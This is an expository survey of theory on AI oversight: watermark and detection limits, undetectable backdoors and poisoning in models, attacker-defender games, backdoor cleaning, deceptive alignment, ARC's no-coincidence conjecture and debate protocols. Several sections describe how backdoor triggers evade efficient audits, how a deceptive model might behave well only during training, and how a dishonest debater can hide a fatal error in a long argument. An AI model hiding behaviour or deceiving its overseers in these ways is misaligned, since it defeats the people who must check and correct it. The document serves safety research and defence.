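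For text, they calculate that 128-bit security against removal would require codewords longer than 2^24 symbols, but they put the longest language model outputs at 2^15 tokens. When they implemented the text version with a DeepSeek model, at reasonable text quality the tokens had so little entropy that even the key holder's detector could not find the watermark.

### Machine text without a watermark

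Detecting unmarked machine-written text is subject to a different limit, which more computing power cannot remove. Let δ be the statistical distance between the texts a model writes and the texts people write. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that every detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ ½ + δ − δ²/2.

The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, counting ties as half. It is 1/2 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If δ = 0.1, no detector can exceed 0.595, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires δ to be at least 0.55. In the paper's experiments, the estimated distance from human text was smaller for more advanced models.

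A watermark can avoid this limit because its detector also has a key. Even if a model wrote exactly like a person (δ = 0), the detector could recognise the model's text by its match with the key.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector has several texts from the same source. For example, a thousand posts might show whether a Twitter account belongs to a bot even if one post doesn't. If the posts are independent, the statistical distance between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. If the distance is δ = 0.1 for one post, it is at least 1 − 0.99^(n/2) for n posts, which is 0.993 for n = 1,000. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes similar bounds for texts that depend on one another.

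More samples do not help if δ is exactly 0, or if nobody knows which texts come from the same source. If no efficient non-uniform test can tell a single machine text from a human one, then a polynomial number of independent texts doesn't help such tests either, by the hybrid argument.

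## Hidden behaviour in model weights

A watermark hides a pattern in a model's outputs. Whoever trains a model can also hide behaviour in its weights, such as a different answer on a few inputs that almost never occur by chance. A bank that buys a loan classifier, for example, can check its accuracy on past applications. If one application in a million triggers the hidden behaviour, a check of 10,000 applications has only a 1 percent chance of including such a case. But the trainer could tell a paying customer exactly how to fill in the form to trigger it.

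A deliberate change of this kind is a *backdoor*, and an input that activates it is a *trigger*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect. This holds for any classifier if the tester has only black-box access, and for some kinds of classifier even if the tester has white-box access. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that for a restricted class of networks, no tester can detect the change with more than a small advantage, however much computation it uses.

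For classifiers that these theorems cover, an efficient audit of the finished model cannot certify that the model has no backdoor. An efficient audit that passed honestly trained models and failed backdoored ones would distinguish the two, which the theorems rule out. For the same reason, an efficient audit cannot certify that small changes to an input never change the classifier's output.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to reduce the risk from backdoors without detecting them. The trainer could prove that they ran an agreed algorithm with random numbers they did not choose. The proof would take considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to decide how to train the model. The customer could train the model a little further, but some backdoors survive this. The customer could also average the model's answers over many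 slightly altered copies of each input, but this works only if they know a limit on how much a trigger differs from an ordinary input.

### A game between attacker and defender

Judging whether a particular input is a trigger is easier than judging whether a model has any triggers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task as a game about a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

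1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random input x* from this distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of random inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender has white-box access to the function, can draw more random inputs, and must say which case it is.

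The rules require the trigger x* to be random, and the attacker must commit to f before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single n-bit input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could make f output 1 at x* and f* output 1 at some other random input. The defender would then almost always receive a function that outputs 1 at a random input, along with another random input where it outputs 0, and could only guess. Under the actual rules, f is almost certainly 0 at x*, so f* has to be 1 there. The defender wins almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it receives.

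If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the largest number d of inputs on which functions in the class can produce all 2^d patterns of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender loses with probability proportional to d · ε, up to a maximum of 1/2, which the defender can achieve by guessing. The defender therefore almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

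No defender can succeed at ε = 1/d. Suppose there are d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, and f is a random pattern. The attacker flips only the answer at x*. With or without the flip, the defender sees a random pattern and a random input, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use the suspect function to train a replacement. They draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs, label them with the suspect function, and predict the answer at the suspicious input from these examples alone. Each sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input where f and f* differ. If it includes none, the prediction will probably match the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. For d = 1,000, ε = 10^−6 and 2,000 repetitions,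 each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5 percent of the time.

### What an efficient defender can do

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, but the defender can use other learning algorithms instead. A class is *efficiently learnable* if an efficient algorithm can find a nearly correct copy of any function in it from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. The defender can run this algorithm and take a vote as before, so every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defence, provided that ε is below one over some polynomial.

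The converse does not hold in general, because a defence can also examine how the function computes its answer. A *decision tree* checks one input bit at a time, branching on each, until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Suppose the trees in a class have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and ε = 2^−60. Let x* reach a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the altered one. Every input that agrees with x* on the bits checked along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees differ on at least a 2^−(a+b) fraction of inputs. This fraction can be at most ε, so a + b is at least 60 and at least one of the depths is 30 or more.

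In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000 · 2^−30, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 30. This takes no longer than running the tree and needs no examples. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples.

They would like to find similar defences for other classes, but simple versions can fail. For Boolean formulas, a simple defence could look for inputs that produce a rare combination of values at some gate. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, even though every gate receives each possible combination on at least one in eight random inputs. A defence of this kind might have to rewrite the formula first.

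If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even if f and f* differ on only one of the 2^n inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of this class is only polynomial in n and ε is 2^−n.

Narrower classes may still have efficient defences. Christiano and colleagues leave this open for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are hard to learn under a standard assumption. A real defender may also know more than the game allows. The attacker in their proof uses a secret key, and a defender who had this key could easily recognise the trigger. Records of how a model was made could therefore be useful even if its weights reveal nothing. (Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for models that behave well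 only during training, but whether ordinary training produces such models is a separate question.)

### Removal without detection

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove backdoors without looking for them. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts modulo 100 gives wrong answers on 15 percent of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute 47 + 38, we pick a random number, say 81, and use the program to compute 47 + 81 = 28 and 38 − 81 = 57, and then 28 + 57 = 85. Each of the three calls fails for about 15 percent of the random numbers we could have picked, so the result is right for at least about 55 percent of them. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the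 most common result almost always gives the right answer, even if the program fails on 47 + 38 itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models by requiring that cleaning give nearly the same result for every sufficiently accurate starting model, so the attacker's choice among those models has almost no effect. Detecting a backdoor requires telling an honest model from a backdoored one, which may be infeasible, but cleaning only has to produce nearly the same result from both. The only assumption about the model is that it is accurate, which the defender can check on random labelled examples, but the method also needs an assumption about the true labels.

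In one class they cover, the labels are close to a linear function of n numbers and the inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded convex region. To clean the answer at an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extends the straight line through the two answers to x*. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median. Each point is uniformly random on its own, so the attacker cannot corrupt many of the answers without making the model noticeably less accurate. This is an advantage over averaging answers near x*, where a backdoor can affect every input.

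This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. But cleaning magnifies small errors by a factor proportional to n, because nearly all random points in a high-dimensional region are close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 centred on x*, two points would typically be 0.98 and 0.99 from x*. If the model's answers at these points are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the cleaned answer is off by 0.197. When the noise in the true labels is not malicious, Goldwasser and colleagues can use labelled examples to reduce the growth of this factor to about n^0.9 and remove any systematic bias.

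The same approach works for polynomials of degree d, with d + 1 points on each line. But the error can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2, ignoring constants. The model must therefore be extremely accurate on most inputs before the defender cleans it.

For functions of n bits, Goldwasser and colleagues can clean the whole model at once if the true labels are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function. A function with outputs 1 and −1 is Fourier-heavy if, when it is written as a weighted sum of parities, every nonzero weight is at least some threshold τ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

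Suppose the suspect model and the Fourier-heavy function both have a root mean square error of at most τ/6 on the true labels. They then differ by at most τ/3, and so do their weights on any parity. A parity that the Fourier-heavy function uses has weight at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, while any other parity has weight at most τ/3. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm can find all the parities with large weights by querying the model. The defender keeps this list, discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. The list is the same for every model that is accurate enough, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

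Cleaning can take much less computation than learning here. If the labels depend on only log₂ n of the n bits, an algorithm that can query the model can clean it in polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. But the theorem again requires a very accurate model, which for n = 1,024 means one that is wrong on fewer than three inputs in 100 million.

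Cleaning has no advantage over collecting new examples unless the labels have some structure. If the true labels were independent coin tosses, the model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the label at x*. Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether broader classes that are common in real data allow cleaning, so their theorems do not yet apply to language models. Their setting also differs from the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chooses the original function and the trigger is random. In the cleaning setting, the labels come from nature and the attacker may choose the input.

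Cleaning one answer at a time takes extra computation after the input arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that such computation can strengthen a defence when attackers choose misleading inputs but do not tamper with the model. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task on which a defender who keeps computing after seeing the inputs can withstand attackers that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources.

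### Backdoors that enter through training data

An attacker who only supplies training data has less control than one who can write the weights directly. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds examples that teach the model to give a chosen bad reply to certain inputs, called triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) asks whether the rule that decides which inputs are triggers can be easy to install this way but infeasible for a defender to recover. The defender needs the rule because blocking known triggers doesn't stop an attacker who can generate new ones.

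Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through the labels of m random examples (x, V(x)), and that the training procedure is otherwise public. Suppose this procedure produces a model that gives the bad reply on nearly all triggers and on almost no other inputs. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure on them, then predict whether a new input is a trigger by checking whether the resulting model gives the bad reply. This prediction is nearly always right, so the training procedure is an algorithm for learning V.

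Therefore, no efficient poisoning procedure can install a rule that is infeasible to learn, such as a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Putting the secret key in the prompt does not help the attacker, since a defender with white-box access can read it there.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023. A list was a trigger if a secretly weighted sum of its numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. One version used only a single secret position. The other used random weights for all sixteen, which makes learning the rule related to the learning with errors problem. The attacker and the defender each trained a copy of the same base model on equally many examples. The attacker's copy was trained to give the bad reply to triggers, and the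 defender's to answer yes or no to whether a list was a trigger.

Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are a type of sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choices. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Accuracy is the average of the accuracy rates on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing scores 0.5. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the others give averages.

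| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word choices | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With sixteen secret weights, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 in accuracy on their own training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Sixteen weights are too few for cryptographic security, so this row shows that ordinary training fails to learn the rule but doesn't show that every efficient algorithm would fail.

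Kaneko also compared how many examples the attacker and the defender needed to reach an error of 5 percent when a trigger had to contain all of k secret strings, for k from 1 to 10. The sample sizes rose in steps from 30 to 10,000. The typical attacker needed either the same number as the typical defender or one step fewer.

The theorem does not cover backdoors that enter through the random numbers used in training, through direct changes to the weights, or through training inputs designed around a secret. It is therefore compatible with the 2022 theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, and it gives no guarantee to a customer who distrusts the trainer.

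Its main limitation is that the defender must already have labelled triggers from the attacker's distribution. In the experiment with lists of numbers, half of all random inputs were triggers. If only one message in a million is a trigger, a defender would have to search through about 10 billion messages to collect 10,000 triggers, and would also need to recognise them.

For the rules with k secret strings, Kaneko tried to get around this by using Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight strings it needed about one step more. With ten strings, most runs had not reached the target after 10,000 examples. The search also had the advantage of looking for inputs that produce the attacker's exact reply, which Kaneko knew but a real defender may not.

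## Whether cryptographic worst cases obstruct AI oversight

The theorems on backdoors show that a model can behave badly on rare inputs without any efficient audit revealing it. One could take this as a sign that nobody can reliably oversee advanced AI. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Models can differ in important ways that no efficient test detects.
2. A neural network of realistic size can contain such a difference.
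3. Ordinary training would produce one, or a capable model would create one itself.
4. The people who oversee the model have nothing better than an efficient test of the finished product.

If all four are true, an overseer who approves a model can't rule out that it will cause serious harm on an input nobody has tried. Cryptography gives good evidence that such differences exist and that networks can contain them, but much less evidence about what training produces or what overseers can do.

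### Whether undetectable differences exist

An overseer who can only query a model will almost never find one altered answer among 2^128, and this limit holds without any unproved assumption. Hiding a difference from someone who can read the weights usually depends on an unproved assumption, and AI has been undermining some of the standard ones. If AI systems keep breaking cryptography, part of the worry about hidden differences could disappear.

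How much of it would disappear depends on which problems turn out to be easy. AI Frontiers describes five possible worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo distinguished in 1995. In three of them (Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland), secure encryption is impossible. *Minicrypt* has one-way functions, ordinary ciphers and digital signatures. *Cryptomania* also allows two strangers to agree on a secret over a public channel, which is impossible in Minicrypt. The article argues that AI has a real chance of showing that all public-key encryption is breakable, which would mean we live in Minicrypt at best.

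Discovering that we live in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, would help overseers who can read a model's weights. Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions together yield public-key encryption, so efficient obfuscators cannot exist in Minicrypt. The theorem that no efficient defender can beat guessing on polynomial-size circuits assumes that such obfuscators exist, so it would not apply. Overseers limited to queries would gain nothing, because the black-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues need only digital signatures, which can be built from one-way functions.

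### What a network can contain

A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of any chosen set of input bits. Let s be the sum of three bits, and let r(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a standard operation for the units of a network. Then

1 − 2·r(s) + 4·r(s − 1) − 4·r(s − 2)

is 1 if s is even and −1 if s is odd.

A transformer can also compute pseudorandom functions in a single pass over its input, if the standard assumptions hold. Theorists usually model such a pass as a constant-depth threshold circuit, and these circuits can compute Naor and Reingold's pseudorandom functions.

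This statement is about circuits that grow with the key length, but a real network with a fixed number of layers can still compute a practical cipher, because practical ciphers are small. Each of the ten rounds of AES looks up single bytes in a table with 256 entries and then adds a few bits modulo 2. Two hidden layers can compute a round, so about twenty layers with a few thousand units each are enough for the whole cipher with a fixed key. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. Training, however, would have to produce such weights without anyone writing them in.

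### Why gradient descent fails on random parities

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) randomly chose a secret set of positions in a d-bit string and trained a network to predict whether the number of ones in those positions was even or odd. The network had a hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to compute any such parity. The task became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network still did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

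Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the average error. With squared error, the secret set affects this direction only through the correlation between the correct labels and the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. One function cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions, because the squares of its correlations with all 2^d parities add up to its own average square. For a random secret set, the gradient therefore varies very little with the set:

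variance of the gradient ≤ G²/2^d,

where G² bounds the average squared size of the network's derivatives.

At d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically at most G/2^15, or about G/33,000. The average over B random examples has a sampling error of around G/√B, so measuring this part takes about a billion examples. At d = 50, the bound falls to G/2^25, which is comparable to the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Making the network deeper or wider does not remove the factor of 2^d.

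This failure is specific to gradient methods. Gaussian elimination can find a 30-bit parity from slightly more than 30 examples. A pseudorandom function is harder, since no efficient algorithm, including gradient descent, can learn it from examples. Kaneko says language models failed to learn a trigger rule with sixteen secret weights because of the lack of correlation.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that an unusual form of gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time, using very small batches of examples and carefully designed starting weights that do not depend on the secret set. The batches must be small because the gradient on a single example carries information about that example's label, which averaging over many examples destroys. Since somebody has to design the starting weights, the theorem is weak evidence that ordinary training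 would learn a random parity by accident.

### Training with intermediate steps

Training works much better when the examples include intermediate results. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network k small images at once, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The network had to output the parity of the slopes. When they trained it only on the final answer, it made no progress for larger k, even after 20,000 steps. When they also trained it on the slope of each line, it achieved good results within 2,500 steps.

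Suppose the secret set contains eight of 32 positions. We can compute the parity of those eight bits in a tree, first for four pairs, then for two groups of four, and finally for all eight. There are about 10.5 million possible sets of eight positions but only 496 possible pairs, so a gradient can carry far more information about a pair than about the full set. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained with these intermediate results can later do without them.

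Training has three stages in this example. In the first, the model sees all the intermediate parities and learns to compute each one from two earlier values. In the second, zeros replace the parities of the four pairs, so the model has to compute them internally. In the third, zeros also replace the parities of the two groups of four. The finished model has one layer for each level of the tree and outputs the answer in a single pass. In general, the method needs log₂ k stages for k secret positions and a number of examples polynomial in the input length.

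The transformer in the proof is heavily simplified. Its attention depends only on positions, and a fixed function multiplies pairs of values. Intermediate steps also help in other results. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for the parity of all input bits when the model writes out its steps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn functions of a few input bits, including parities, from either reinforcement learning or worked examples.

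Training can therefore put a computation into the weights that would be very hard to learn from the final answers alone, and the model's written output may show no trace of it. But whoever wrote the training examples had to know the secret positions, and an overseer who kept those examples could read the positions from the intermediate results in them.

### Models that write code or make plans

The lower bounds for gradient descent apply when a model must learn an unknown function from examples. A capable model that writes code does not face this problem, because the description of AES is public and a program can generate its own random key. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that parity is also difficult only because the set of positions is random and unknown. The failure at 30 bits is therefore weak evidence about what a capable model could put into a program it writes or into another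 model it helps to train.

Such a model would still have to get its code past the overseer. Anyone who reads plain code can see a key in it, and the obfuscators with security proofs are far too slow to use. The model would also need permission to run the code or change the other model's weights, and an overseer can refuse permission or record these actions.

A model that plans could do harm without using cryptography. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model works out that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and behaves badly once it sees clues that training is over. Christiano and colleagues developed their attacker-defender game at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), partly to study this possibility. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the deceptive model to the backdoored function, a reliably well-behaved model to the original function,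 the clues to the trigger, and the training process to the attacker.

The clues that trigger a deceptive model's misbehaviour must be rare, because training would correct misbehaviour triggered by common ones. In the analogous game, a defender with unlimited computing time wins when triggers are rare enough, but ARC doubts that the winning strategy would work on a deceptive model. The defender trains replacement models on random inputs and relies on the trigger not being among those inputs. A deceptive model's trigger comes from its own reasoning, and the replacements might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

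The theorem in which efficient defenders lose is also an imperfect guide to trained systems, because it uses an obfuscated pseudorandom function, and ARC agrees that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. Those who think worst-case theorems reveal little about trained systems mainly argue that the theorems prove some model defeats every efficient test, while gradient descent reaches only some of the possible models and has trouble finding cryptographic ones. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that no general method of filtering from outside the model works for every model, though they grant that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way.

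ARC replies that a trained network's weights may be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still cannot read most of what the network computes. That seems right, but it changes the claim, because better tools could make such a network readable, while no efficient tool can undo secure obfuscation.

### What an overseer has besides a test

In the definition of indistinguishability, the tester has only a sample or an oracle. An overseer at the company that trains a model can also have the model's weights, a record of its training, and control over the random numbers used in training.

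Poisoned labels alone cannot install a trigger rule that is infeasible to learn, by Kaneko's theorem, so such a rule has to enter by another route. An overseer who runs the training can close several such routes by generating fresh random numbers, logging every change to the weights and blocking any outside service the model might consult. These precautions work against a person who plants a backdoor but do less against deceptive alignment, where there may be no secret key to find.

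Overseers can also use stronger AI systems as testers, and such systems have already found attacks that human experts missed. Against a well-designed cipher, however, making a tester 1,000 times faster offsets only about ten extra key bits. A hider who can choose the key length can easily add enough bits to defeat faster testers, but structure that arises by accident in training has no such protection.

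An overseer can also demand a proof instead of judging an answer. For software, a computer-checked proof can cover every input, including those that no test would reach. The overseer then doesn't have to find a hidden flaw, because it rejects any program without a valid proof. But someone must first state exactly what the program should do, and many good answers, such as most medical opinions, have no short formal proof.

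### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC hopes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation that a computer can check, even if the explanation isn't a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this idea for *reversible* circuits, in which every gate can be undone. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the property of interest is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

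For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them leads to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability that there are none is roughly

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

which is about 10^−445 for n = 10. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the final zeros into ones.

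The conjecture is that some efficient algorithm can recognise all such reasons, given a suitable hint of polynomial length. Every circuit with the property must have a hint that makes the algorithm accept, and 99 percent of random reversible circuits must have no such hint.

If the algorithm had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists, and ARC, think is false. It would mean that every logical formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none. The 99 percent version is easier because the algorithm may accept a circuit for its suspicious structure, even if the circuit lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n patterns of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and on average about one of them produces an output that also does. The probability that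 none does, and therefore that the property holds, is about 1/e, or 37 percent. The algorithm could accept all circuits of this kind without checking further.

According to the forum version of *A computational no coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and ARC's research agenda partly depends on it. The author adds in the comments that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

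The conjecture is compatible with the existence of secure obfuscation. A hint for an obfuscated circuit could include the original program and the random choices the obfuscator made. Such a hint may exist even if nobody can find it from the finished circuit. In a later post, a researcher at ARC accepts that obfuscated weights would make analysis of the finished model hopeless in the worst case. The plan is therefore to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears.

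ARC would use this record to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. Testing *n* random inputs cannot give a useful estimate for events much rarer than 1 in *n*. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. For simple networks with random weights, ARC now has an algorithm that estimates the average output from the weights alone, with less computation than sampling needs. Trained networks are harder because their weights are not random. According to the same post, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

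### Obfuscated arguments

For questions without a formal proof, an overseer could use *debate*, in which one AI system defends an answer and another attacks it. If a claim is too complicated for a human judge, the defender splits it into simpler claims and the opponent chooses one to challenge. They repeat this until the judge can check the remaining claim directly.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters can't write out the whole argument because a version that people can check step by step may be polynomially longer than the AI's own computation. If its length grows as the cube of the computation's length, for example, a computation of a million steps needs an argument of 10^18 steps. Debate needs to examine only one path through this argument.

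Debate works in theory if the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a problem with debaters whose power is limited. In experiments with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was false without knowing which step was wrong.

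They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks a number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest side's proof must contain an error somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. If one step in a million is wrong, checking 1,000 random steps finds an error only 0.1 percent of the time.

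Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a primality proof. Their evidence from physics questions is more worrying. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied, and found no feature that separated these from honest arguments. Honest arguments were also long and often required the judge to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step. They conclude that a judge can essentially trust only claims that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

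### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to locate the error. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into q smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she wins an amount proportional to his error, and otherwise she loses that amount. In the last round, people judge the remaining claim.

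Suppose Alice defends the claim that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and asserting that each contains no factor. If neither player has any idea which range contains the smallest factor, Bob can give each assertion a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

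Bob can do this in general because his probabilities don't have to be correct. They only have to meet Dwork and colleagues' standard of outcome indistinguishability, with Alice as the tester. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a circuit with access to Alice's strategy can compute such probabilities. To keep Alice's average gain from deception below η over d rounds, its size is on the order of

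q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

for n-bit questions. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for q = 2 but about a billion for q = 10, so Alice may split each claim into only a few parts.

Bob could also use low probabilities to attack a correct argument. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows the answer to every smaller claim and her argument is *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, suppose the claim is that most of a large number of studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, this happens with probability at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all q of its parts to be true has ρ = q.

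The protocol needs stability only to accept correct arguments. It rejects some true claims because their arguments are unstable, but a dishonest Alice still gains almost nothing on average from an unstable argument. The main theorem in the first version of the paper had an error because stability was defined with conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability that each part is wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

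The protocol saves computation only for fairly stable arguments. An honest Alice can guarantee an average payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), and η must be smaller than this for the payoffs to separate honesty from deception. Bob's circuit therefore grows at least like ρ^(2d), while the full argument has up to q^d steps. By these bounds, a long debate takes less computation than checking every step only if ρ² is less than q. A mathematical proof in which every step must be right has ρ = q, so it does not meet this condition.

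Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if Alice knows the answers to nearly all questions and has stable arguments for them, she answers nearly all questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium of the game. At such an equilibrium, Alice chooses the best strategy she can, given that Bob will respond as well as he can. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and it assumes that people judge the final claims correctly. If Alice cannot find stable arguments that she knows to be right, her average payoff, which the people running the training can measure, falls below a known threshold.
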